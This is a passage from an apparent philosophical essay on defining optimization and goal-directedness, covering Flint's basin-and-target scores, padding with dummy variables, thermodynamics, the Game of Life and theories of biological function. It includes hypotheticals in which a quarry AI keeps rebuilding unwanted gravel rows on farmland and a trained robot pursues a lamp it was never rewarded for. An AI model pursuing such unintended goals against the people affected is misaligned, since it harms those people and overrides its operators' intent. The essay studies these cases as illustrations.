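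Dependence on a frame is mostly harmless for Flint's purposes, as long as people state the frame. But it is a defect in the classic theory, which was supposed to identify goals as properties of the systems themselves. The defect is smaller for a torpedo than for a billiard table, because a torpedo knocked off course turns back toward the ship whether we draw the boundary around the torpedo alone or include the ship and the sea. A theorist could require a goal to survive reasonable changes of boundary, but would then have to say which changes are reasonable.

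MacDermott and colleagues suggest a different reading of the dependence. They regard their score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a system's goal-directedness, so a low score may only mean that somebody measured the wrong variables. This would suit the cyberneticians better, because the goal could remain in the system while only the evidence for it changed. But they would then have to say what the goal is apart from the evidence, and their theory defined goals by the behaviour that provides that evidence.

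An unstated frame can cause practical harm. In a common design for learning programs, a critic predicts the reward for each possible action and an actor uses those predictions to choose what to do. Kenton and colleagues describe a plausible-looking diagram that treats only the critic as an agent. Since the critic is only trying to make accurate predictions, a standard analysis of this diagram implies that the program isn't trying to influence the world or its own reward. In fact, the actor and critic together are trying to influence both. The researchers' algorithms find two agents, while a coarser description that leaves out the exchange between actor and critic shows a single agent trying to influence the world and its reward. Both descriptions are accurate, though they draw different boundaries, and neither supports the mistaken conclusion.

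## A state space padded with extra variables

Two people who agree on a system's boundary can still disagree about how strongly it optimizes. The score log₂(basin ÷ target) also depends on which variables they use to describe the system and how they compare the sizes of two sets of states.

### Ten bits plus k

One of Flint's readers pointed out that an observer can add irrelevant dummy variables to the description of a system and stipulate that they go to zero after each step. Each dummy variable enlarges the basin, because it can start at any value. The target set stays the same size, because they all end at zero. The reader concluded that this can make any such system seem an arbitrarily powerful optimizer.

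The marble in the bowl with 1,024 cells scores 10 bits. If we add k dummies, each of which can start as 0 or 1, there are 1,024 × 2ᵏ starting configurations. They all lead to the one in which the marble is in the lowest cell and every dummy is 0, so the score is

log₂(1,024 × 2ᵏ ÷ 1) = 10 + k bits

With 90 dummy variables added, the marble scores 100 bits, although nothing about the marble or the bowl has changed. A rock that never moves scores zero bits by itself and 90 bits with the dummy variables added.

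The increase comes from resetting the extra variables. If they kept their values, the target set would have to include every combination of those values, and the factor of 2ᵏ would cancel. An observer can also raise the score without adding variables, by leaving the lowest cell whole and cutting each of the other 1,023 into four.

| Description of the marble | Basin | Target set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
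| 1,024 cells | 1,024 | 1 | 10 bits |
| k extra variables that keep their values | 1,024 × 2ᵏ | 2ᵏ | 10 bits |
| k dummies that go to zero, all zero in the target | 1,024 × 2ᵏ | 1 | 10 + k bits |
| k dummies that go to zero, with any values in the target | 1,024 × 2ᵏ | 2ᵏ | 10 bits |
| Every cell except the lowest cut into four | 4,093 | 1 | 12 bits |

The fourth row shows a simple way to avoid the problem of dummies. If we ask only whether the marble reaches the lowest cell, the target set includes every configuration with the marble there, whatever the values of the dummies, and the score stays at 10 bits. However, this conflicts with the best repair for nested targets, which was to take the smallest set that the system reaches and never leaves, because every dummy in that set is at zero. We can name the outcome first, as Braithwaite and Nagel did when they defined plasticity with respect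 to an outcome, but then somebody has to choose it.

### Clearing a register

Flint can reject pure dummy variables, because configurations are supposed to be physical arrangements of atoms, and a variable that exists only in a description isn't part of one. The same reader's second example, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0, is physically real. We can make its score as large as we like by giving the variable more bits. If the program clears a 64-bit register, it scores 64 bits. The square-root program, with numbers of the same length, scores about 62, because it reaches one of its two roots from about half of the numbers it can store. The reader objected that these scores don't match our intuitive sense of how difficult an optimization problem is.

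The register differs physically from the dummies. The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit that could have been 0 or 1 releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Clearing a million random bits therefore releases at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, while resetting a million dummies releases nothing. The register's high score reflects a real change, even if that change is as uninteresting as a marble's descent.

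The reader suggested also considering how many other optimizing systems have the same target set. This might lower the register's rank, since many simple programs leave a register at zero, such as one that repeatedly halves the number and drops the remainder. But we would then need a way to count systems as well as states.

### Exact states don't converge

Another of Flint's readers objected that no closed physical system meets the definition, because entropy tends to increase. When a mushroom grows from spores in a sealed box of soil and air, the reader argued, there are vastly more ways to arrange the atoms into a full-grown mushroom than into soil with the nutrients to grow one, so the target set is larger than the basin. Flint's earlier point that full-grown trees make up a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of their atoms doesn't answer this objection, because the definition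 compares the target set with the basin.

The objection has a basis in mechanics. Daniel C explains in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* that the laws of physics are reversible, so two different exact states can't lead to the same one. Suppose a world has finitely many states and a system never leaves a certain set of eight. Those eight states must lead to eight different states within the set, which leaves none for an outside state to lead to. The largest basin is therefore the target set itself and the score is zero, so every closed system in such a world is like the bottle cap.

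Liouville's theorem gives the corresponding result for classical mechanics, in which states vary continuously. An exact state specifies the position and momentum of every particle. If we follow any set of exact states of a closed system forward in time, the set may stretch into long, thin threads, but its total volume stays the same. Flint's time limit T doesn't change this, because the volume is the same at every moment.

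A pendulum with friction seems to contradict this only because describing it by its angle and angular speed omits the molecules of the air and the support, which friction sets moving faster. In that description, the area of any set of states shrinks in proportion to e^(−ct), where c depends on the friction. With c at 0.1 per second, the area falls to 1% after 46 seconds. But two swings that have died down to the same rest still differ in the exact motion of those molecules. Similarly, if a marble reaches the lowest cell from 1,024 exact starting states, its surroundings must end in at least 1,024 different states, so the heat there now holds the 10 bits of information about where the marble started.

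A target set that is smaller than the basin therefore appears only in a coarser description, which groups many exact states together or leaves some variables out. One of Flint's own statements of the definition allows this, since it refers to the configuration of "some part of the universe". Daniel C likewise concludes that an agent can reduce the entropy only of a subsystem, and lists three ways to do it:

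- The agent can release heat into the environment.
- It can record the subsystem's state in its own memory. In a famous thought experiment, Maxwell's demon uses a small door to gather a gas on one side of a room, and has to keep a record of where each molecule came from.
- It can use information that it already shares with the subsystem to erase the subsystem's copy.

All three ways require the sort of division that Flint wanted to avoid, but in the closed whole the exact states never converge.

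### The universe and a metal bar

Flint's conclusion that the universe barely counts as an optimizing system depends on counting exact arrangements. The reader who proposed the metal bar as an optimizer thought this conclusion was wrong whichever way we count. If we count macrostates, which group all the arrangements that look the same on a large scale, equilibrium may be a single macrostate, and the universe is an extremely powerful optimizer that takes almost forever to reach it. If we count exact arrangements, the target set should be identical to the basin, because no force pushes the universe out of the less disordered arrangements; there are just far fewer of them. The reader preferred to count macrostates because people care about those.

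We can compare the two ways of counting in a simple model of a metal bar. Suppose the bar contains 100 packets of heat, each of which moves at random between the left and right halves. The temperature counts as even if each half has between 40 and 60 packets. A macrostate is the number of packets on the left, from 0 to 100, and 21 of these 101 macrostates have an even temperature, so the bar scores log₂(101 ÷ 21), or about 2.3 bits. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ exact states, or ways to assign the individual packets to the halves. About 96% of them have an even temperature, so by this count the score is about 0.05 bits. The bar also strays outside the even range about 4% of the time. In a real bar, with vastly more packets, such large deviations are too rare to notice, and the score from exact states is practically zero.

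When a 5-gram marble rolls down by one centimetre and friction turns its energy into heat, the number of exact states available to the whole system grows by a factor of more than e to the power of 10¹⁷. Almost all the exact states of a closed system with that energy therefore have the marble at the bottom. The marble's target set nearly fills its basin, just as the universe's does. Only the universe seems so weak because Flint counts its states exactly and the marble's coarsely.

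The colleague who thought of the one-way cap rejected this use of size altogether. The colleague argued that a system should count as a strong optimizer if it gets nearly everything in its basin into the target set, whatever the relative sizes of the two sets. By this standard the universe is a strong optimizer, but we have no reason to disregard a target so large that it is easy to hit.

The reader who gave the metal bar example also worried about applying the definition to AI. A neural network's weights are the numbers that determine what it computes, and a program might happen to keep their average size within a certain range. Anyone who describes the network by that average will find a target set. The definition includes no rule for choosing which of the many averages we could calculate are worth attention.

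### Counting boards in the Game of Life

Some of these choices are easier to examine in an artificial world with discrete states, such as Conway's Game of Life, where every cell of a grid is either alive or dead. A live cell survives a step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar used this world to make Flint's measures more precise.

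In this model, an agent is a pattern of live cells, and its environment is another pattern, called a context, into which the agent is inserted. A target is a set of boards. The agent is robust for a target within a set of contexts if the board eventually reaches the target from every context in the set. The basin of attraction is the largest such set. Disturbances are part of the context, which can include, for example, a glider (a small pattern that travels diagonally) on course to hit the agent later.

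Krakovna and Kumar match several patterns with Flint's examples. An eater absorbs gliders that arrive along certain paths and ends up alone on the board, like a ball that ends up at the bottom of a valley. They compare a glider to a satellite because neither returns to its old path after a disturbance. A block, a square of four live cells that never changes, corresponds to the bottle cap.

Their boards are infinite, and they don't settle how to measure the size of a set, so they don't calculate any scores. The options they consider include the number of patterns in the set, the average number of live cells and the shortest description length. The choice affects their results on retargetability. A glider gun is a pattern that keeps emitting gliders, and rotating it sends them to a different quarter of the board. The rotation is a small change by description length, but it alters many cells.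 Changing the input of a computer built from Life patterns is a small change by every measure they consider.

We can work out scores for a small set of boards, the 16 patterns possible within one two-by-two square on an otherwise empty grid. The 11 patterns with two or fewer live cells lead to an empty board after at most one step, and the five with three or four lead to a block. The empty board therefore scores log₂(11), or 3.5 bits, and the block scores log₂(5), or 2.3 bits. The block repairs itself after losing any one cell, but a live cell placed next to it can destroy it.

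The example also shows how Life differs from physics, since eleven different boards lead to the same board, which reversible laws don't allow. In *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (2022), Alex Altair therefore recommends that researchers also study artificial worlds in which no two states have the same successor. On a finite board, such a world always returns to its original state. Altair adds in the discussion that a reversible world with finitely many states allows no long-term optimization, because it visits all its accessible states equally often.

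In the discussion of Krakovna and Kumar's study, a reader questioned their use of death and high entropy as examples of optimizing systems. There are too many ways to be dead, and high entropy by definition covers a great many states, so neither is a small target. Krakovna and Kumar replied that they had meant only the empty board, a single state that the system reaches from many boards with a few scattered live cells.

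If the empty board qualifies, so does every finite pattern, because stray live cells far from the pattern also die out. These cells are dummy variables that are actually part of the board. Suppose we pick k places more than two cells from the pattern and from one another, and put a live cell in some of them. Each of these cells dies in one step, whatever the pattern is, so the k places add k bits to the pattern's score.

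### Which repairs remove the padding

Dummy variables meet Nagel's requirement that variables be independent, because a dummy added to the description of a marble can start with any value wherever the marble is. The requirement does exclude redundant variables, such as the marble's position in inches when the description already gives it in centimetres, but these cause no trouble because they don't add any configurations.

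The reader who had questioned death as a target proposed a different use of independence, which was to divide the universe into parts that don't influence each other and analyse each separately. Otherwise, if two planets 20 light-years from Earth are about to collide, the universe is an optimizing system for that collision, whatever people on Earth are doing. Under this proposal, the padded marble splits into a marble that scores 10 bits and a set of dummy variables that scores k. An observer could prevent the split by stipulating that the dummy variables go to zero only when the marble reaches the lowest cell, but in a physical system something would have to connect them to the marble.

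A preference for simple descriptions excludes the dummy variables if we require the shortest description that predicts the marble's motion. Subtracting a description's length from the score isn't enough, because "add 1,000 variables that go to zero" is a short instruction that adds 1,000 bits. But requiring the shortest predictive description again means deciding beforehand what it has to predict, and it doesn't lower the score for clearing a register, whose contents are exactly what we want to predict.

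The reader who raised the problem of dummy variables considered a preference for simplicity but thought the result would still depend on the observer's assumptions. The reader hoped for something like the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. By this theorem, changing the programming language changes that length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string.

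Daniel C uses Kolmogorov complexity to define the entropy of an individual state without relying on anyone's beliefs about it, and reports an argument that the choice of computer makes little difference in realistic cases. But someone must still group the exact states and encode them as strings before calculating the entropy. If the encoding includes 1,000 dummy variables, a typical starting state takes about 1,000 bits more to specify than the final one, so the dummies still count toward the measured drop in entropy.

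A fixed reference measure gives every set of states a size before anyone proposes a target. Dovetail's *Optimization* explicitly requires a probability measure on the state space to measure optimization in bits. If a marble starts in the lowest cell half the time, for example, reaching that cell counts as 1 bit instead of 10. Dummy variables add no bits if the measure gives probability 1 to their starting at zero. An observer also can't gain 2 bits by dividing cells, because the pieces have the same total probability as the original cell.

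The volume in Liouville's theorem is a natural candidate, because the laws of motion preserve it and observers don't choose it. But for a complete closed system, it gives the marble a score of practically zero. We can use it for a subsystem instead, but then the score depends on which subsystem we choose.

A less ambitious fix is to compare only systems that we describe in the same way, which solves part of the problem. With three possible obstacles in the bowl, the marble alone scored 7 bits and the marble with a robot scored 10. If we add k dummy variables to both descriptions, the scores become 7 + k and 10 + k, and the difference is still 3 bits. The ratio changes, so we shouldn't call one system "twice as strong" as another.

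A shared description can still favour one system. Suppose there are no obstacles, but the room has k light switches, which the robot always turns off. If the target requires the switches to be off, the system with the robot scores 10 + k bits, while the marble alone scores 10. If the target doesn't include the switches, both systems score 10. The switches are real and the robot controls them, so neither description is mistaken.

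### Ashby's semaphore

The classic writers knew that observers choose the variables. According to *Some commentary on Ashby's cybernetics*, Ashby defined a system as a set of state variables that someone selects from observations of a real thing. He also recognized that the number of states can depend on the observer. *Quantity of Variety*, a paraphrase of one of his chapters, defines the variety of a set as the number of elements in it that an observer can distinguish. In its example, a signaller has two arms, each of which can take eight positions. A nearby observer can distinguish 64 signals (6 bits), but a distant one who can't tell the left arm from the right can distinguish only 36 (about 5.2 bits).

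Dummy variables caused less trouble for the system-property theory because its tests of plasticity and persistence give a yes-or-no answer about a stated outcome. A marble passes them with respect to the lowest point of the bowl whether we describe it with no dummies or with 90, and a rock that never moves still fails with respect to its own position. Dummies matter only if somebody includes them in the outcome. They became a bigger problem when alignment researchers started ranking systems by comparing the sizes of sets. The classic theory couldn't rank a marble against a torpedo, since both pass its tests, but adding variables didn't change that result.

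## A marble used as an organ of balance

Adding variables to the description of a marble changes the marble's score but not its motion. Bedau describes another change that leaves the motion the same but seems to give the marble a purpose.

A creature's organ of balance could be a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, with the creature keeping its balance as long as the object stays at the bottom. People could also test how steady a surface is by putting a bowl on it and watching the marble inside. The organ and the instrument each have a function, and each is at least part of a goal-directed system. The same bowl and marble on a shelf have no function, yet gravity brings the marble back in the same way in all three cases. If Bedau is right about these cases, no condition on how the marble moves can determine whether it has a purpose.

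### A benefit for somebody

Bedau thinks the marble on the shelf lacks value. A woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, and the people who use a steam engine benefit from its governor, but a pendulum can come to rest without benefiting anyone.

Bedau argues that the organ and the instrument do not have goals merely because they belong to larger, more complex systems. A solar system with many moons, rings and comets can contain a simple equilibrium system without giving that simple system a goal. On his view, the creature and the user matter because there must be somebody to benefit.

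But besides value, the solar system also lacks anything that uses its equilibrium system the way the creature and the user use the marble. Both respond to where the marble is. We can separate the two explanations by imagining a robot that came together by accident on an empty planet and uses a marble to stay upright. The robot does nobody any good. If its marble still seems to have a function as a sensor, then the marble on the shelf may have no function because it has no role in feedback, rather than because it has no value.

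When Bedau calls one thing, X, good for another, Y, this means roughly that:

- Y is the kind of thing that has interests of its own;
- those interests don't depend on how anyone else values Y;
- X promotes Y's interests or is part of them.

Water is good for a plant, even though the plant presumably has no attitude toward water. The vortex in a draining bathtub also needs water to continue, but the water isn't good for it, because a vortex can't be better or worse off. Bedau admits that explaining this difference would require a theory of value, and relies on most people agreeing that the difference exists.

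Bedau adds two qualifications in a note. Value is necessary for having a goal but not sufficient, so a bottle cap doesn't have a goal just because it benefits a thirsty person. A system can also have a goal without doing any good, if an appropriate person believed or intended that it would.

The proposal may seem circular, because a tradition going back to Aristotle explains what is good for a thing by its natural purpose. Bedau replies that the proposal is compatible with other theories of value, and that even the traditional theory might not produce a circle when worked out in detail. If it does, purpose and value could still help explain each other, since people can understand what a purpose is without noticing its connection with value.

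### Rows of gravel

We can add Bedau's condition to Flint's definition by requiring that the target set be good for some being, or at least that somebody intended it to be good. This excludes the marble on the shelf and the galaxy with a black hole, but still includes the building crew and, as long as somebody wants the answer, the square-root program.

Suppose a company trains an AI to sort stone in a quarry, and the AI ends up covering the surrounding farmland with neat rows of gravel that nobody wanted. When people clear the rows away, it puts them back. The AI reaches the same result from many starting points and despite serious obstacles, so the AI and the farmland together are an optimizing system under Flint's definition. The version that requires a benefit excludes them because nobody gains from the rows.

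The only evidence that the rows are good for the AI itself is that it keeps making them. That isn't enough, because a marble keeps returning to the bottom of its bowl without having an interest in being there. If we say that the AI has an interest in the rows because they are its goal, the definition is circular again. Bedau's defence of circular definitions doesn't help here, because we are unsure both whether the AI has interests and whether it has a goal.

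It would be more consistent to say that the AI only behaves as if it had a goal, a distinction Bedau already makes. That answer is reasonable for Bedau, who was explaining purpose, not danger, but the distinction makes no difference to the farmers. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page on ranking a system's states, keeps the two matters separate and notes that an optimizing system may contain no optimizer, and therefore "no one" to say which states are better or worse.

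### Clots and flat slopes

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, propose that all goal-directed activities can go right or wrong. An organism has to act when action is necessary and only then, at the right time, and toward the right object. They don't tie this standard to consciousness or intention, so it also applies to processes inside the body.

Their main example is blood clotting. A damaged blood vessel exposes the protein collagen, and platelets respond to a short sequence of amino acids in it. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker because it indicates an injury but is not the injury itself. A fatty plaque in an artery can present the same sequence when there is no injury. The platelets respond to it in the same way, but the resulting clot is a mistake and may block the artery.

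This helps with an objection that Matthen and Levy raised against Nagel in 1984. In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells, so Nagel seems committed to saying that destroying those cells is its goal. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infectious agents. The immune system attacks the wrong cells because it can't distinguish their markers from those of an infection.

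Machines can make similar errors. The code in *The ground of optimization* stops when the slope is smaller than 0.00000001, because a slope near zero usually means that the guess has reached a root. But the function is also flat at 0, the top of its hump. If someone overwrites the guess with a number within about a billionth of 0, the program stops there, far from either root. It is natural to call this a misidentification, like the clot on the plaque. Flint's definition implies only that such guesses are outside the basin of attraction.

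We call the program's wrong answer a mistake because somebody wanted the square root of two. For organisms, Hill and colleagues take the standard from effective action in the environment, especially action that helps them survive, but the program has no life to preserve. Their definition of a marker also refers to the object toward which behaviour is goal-directed, so we can't use markers to find out whether a system has a goal. Their project was to describe goal-directedness before explaining it, so this isn't a fault in their work. But if a marble sticks to chewing gum halfway down a bowl, we can't call that a mistake unless we already know that the marble was supposed to reach the bottom.

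### What selection and training leave behind

A trait's history can supply the missing standard. According to the selected-effects theory, which is widely held in the philosophy of biology, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection preserved it. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce.

The theory can explain Bedau's comparison, at least for the organ. Selection would have preserved the organ because it helped the creature's ancestors keep their balance, but it never preserved the marble on the shelf for returning to the bottom. The theory can also explain why a cat crouches at an empty mousehole, if crouching at mouseholes caught mice in the past. But it needs some limits. The philosopher Christopher Boorse described a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair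 it, even though poisoning people isn't the leak's function.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, extends the historical approach to trained programs. In supervised learning, the training process compares each of a program's answers with the correct one and adjusts the program accordingly. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, learned in this way to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Butlin holds that training can give parts of such a program functions but doesn't give the whole program a goal, because its answers don't affect which pictures come next.

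In reinforcement learning, a program's moves affect both its rewards, such as points in an Atari game, and the situations it faces next. Training can therefore preserve a move that earns nothing immediately but makes a high score possible later. Butlin argues that a program acquires a goal when its learning is sensitive to means and ends in this way. On this view, the program keeps its goal even if it stops learning, whereas Kenton and colleagues' test for agents usually excludes a program that no longer adapts. By Butlin's reasoning, a language model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent, but further training with rewards over a series of outputs could make it one.

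Suppose someone uses supervised learning to train a second program to copy every move of the first. Butlin counts only the original as an agent, because the copy's training compared its moves with the correct ones and ignored their consequences. Butlin also accepts that if a perfect replica of a person emerged by chance from a swamp, it would not immediately be an agent. In each pair, as with Bedau's marbles, both members behave alike but only one has a goal.

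This distinction doesn't help predict effects, since the copy wins the same games. A defender could reply that the copy may fail in situations that weren't in its training data, which is often a good reason to care how someone trained a program. But such a failure would be a difference in behaviour, which Flint's definition can already account for.

### The lamp and the charger

Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) discusses an example in which history and present behaviour seem to indicate different ends. Some freshwater plankton change their depth during the day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, which experiments with artificial lamps could confirm, but that the function of this behaviour is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha suggests that the function is more likely something such as avoiding predators, but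 agrees that a behaviour's function can be something correlated with its goal.

Training can produce a similar split. Suppose a company rewards a robot for reaching its charger, and every training room has a lamp beside the charger. When the lamp and charger are later placed at opposite ends of a room, the robot goes to the lamp, and returns there whenever someone pushes it away. Under Flint's definition, the target is the lamp. Under a historical account that bases the goal on what the company rewarded, the goal is the charger and the robot is failing. Flint's answer is more useful for predicting where the robot will be. Filan's original worry about trained networks concerned cases like this.

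Going to the lamp earned rewards just as reliably as going to the charger, so a defender of the historical account could say that the robot's goal was the lamp all along. But the same history also fits the charger as the goal, just as the robot's behaviour in the training rooms fit both. Okasha makes a related point about biology, that picking one effect in a causal chain as "the" function is partly a matter of convention.

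It seems better for the defender to keep both answers. To say that the robot's goal has departed from its training, we have to compare what it does now with what the company rewarded, which we can learn only from the robot's history. Developers who know only that the robot goes to the lamp can't tell whether anything has gone wrong. So history is worth recording alongside an optimizing system's target set, but including it in the definition would give the wrong target in this case.

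Appealing to history also works poorly for goals that nothing has ever reached. Selection and training preserve what has worked, and no program has ever found a fraction whose square is exactly 2. We can still say that the search program is for finding one, because its designer intended it to. This works for a program with a designer, but it explains the program's purpose by the designer's, which the system-property theorists wanted to avoid.

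### Powers and fields

The realist view that Tugby recommends does not try to define goals in other terms. It holds that the cat would chase a mouse if one appeared because the cat has a real property directed at catching one, whereas the system-property theorist holds that the cat has this goal because it would chase a mouse if one appeared. On the realist view, finks and antidotes can therefore interfere with what the cat does without changing its goal.

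Philosophers disagree about what this directedness is. Some compare it to the way a thought can be about something that doesn't exist, some treat it as a relation between properties, and others take it as basic. All three allow a goal to exist even if nothing achieves it, but the marble is still a problem. Tugby suggests that goal-directed powers might be the plastic and persistent ones, and notes that if the threshold is low, most or even all powers might qualify. A marble in a bowl meets a low threshold, so realists also have to choose between grading systems by how goal-directed they are and finding a further condition.

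It is also unclear how anyone could use the realist view to test a program, since we would still have to read its code or observe what it does. A realist can borrow Okasha's point against Nagel that what makes something goal-directed is a different matter from how we can tell. This defends realism well, but people who want to find dangerous systems need a way to tell. Adding an irreducible power to the square-root program wouldn't change any of its guesses. Tugby allows that such powers may depend on lower-level ones without being reducible to them, so realism needn't conflict with the physics of the computer, but it adds nothing to the prediction.

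McShea and Babcock argue that a goal-directed thing gets its direction from outside, from a larger field that surrounds it and can guide it back wherever it strays. The sound of a ship guides a torpedo this way, and signals from a phone correct a modern watch, whereas an old mechanical watch that falls behind has nothing to correct it. "Outside" is relative to the thing being guided, so a chemical gradient in an embryo can be outside a cell but inside the embryo. The ball in a bowl also fits their account, with gravity as its field.

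Hill and colleagues object to this account with the example of *C. elegans*, a small worm that lives on rotting food. Some harmful bacteria smell like its food, so it approaches them, but after being infected it can learn to avoid the smell. The bacteria and their smell haven't changed, but the worm now moves away. McShea and Babcock can reply that they never denied the importance of inner mechanisms. The worm still uses the smell to locate the bacteria, and its nervous system determines how it responds. But then we can't infer the goal from the field alone.

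The square-root program is a harder case for McShea and Babcock. The function whose slope guides the guess is a short formula in the computer's memory. The formula doesn't physically surround the guess, as a field would have to, even if we could call it external. So their externalist account must either exclude a clear optimizer or treat the surrounding field as a metaphor. They reject the second option when they apply their theory to human wants, insisting that the field must literally contain what it directs.

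Unlike Flint's definition, this account also requires a distinction between the guide and the thing it guides. But the distinction matters to someone who wants to redirect a system, since moving the source of the sound field that guides a torpedo may be easier than rewiring the torpedo.

### Whether a prediction needs a purpose

Most of these repairs address whether a system has a purpose, whereas Flint wanted to find systems that could reshape the world. *Defining optimization* gives a similar reason for wanting a definition, namely that the danger of powerful AI comes from its ability to strongly optimize its environment. The AI that makes rows of gravel has this ability whether or not anyone benefits, and so does a copy made by supervised learning.

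Dovetail considers agents especially dangerous because, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, they are "trying" to change things. If trying requires the right training history, the copy isn't trying, although it is just as dangerous as the original. If trying means finding ways around obstacles, we can test for it without settling the system's purpose.

Purposes can still help us make predictions, because people and animals often protect what is useful to them. Suppose the marble can be in any of 1,024 positions and the bowl can be whole or broken, which makes 2,048 configurations. The target is the configuration with the bowl whole and the marble at the bottom. When the bowl is on the shelf, only the 1,024 configurations with a whole bowl lead to the target, so the score is log₂(1,024) = 10 bits. If people use the bowl as an instrument and always replace it when it breaks, all 2,048 configurations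 lead to the target, and the score is 11 bits.

Bedau's marbles move alike only while the bowl is intact. The benefit to the users affects what happens after the bowl breaks, but we can predict that effect by including the users in the system, without deciding whether the marble has acquired a purpose.

It may not be possible to settle that objectively. Okasha doubts that growing embryos, migrating birds, engines and people with plans have enough in common to form a natural kind, a group that belongs together because of how the world is. We may group them only because they all remind us of someone consciously pursuing an aim. Okasha thinks inner representations of goals are the most promising basis for a natural kind, but it isn't clear that every such system has them. Flint's definition can apply to all these systems even if they have no deeper similarity, because it only describes where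 they tend to end up.

However, we do need purposes to say that something is broken. Flint's definition correctly predicts what the thermostat with the bad sensor will do, but to know that someone should repair it, we also need to know what it was meant to do, or that the people in the room are too hot.
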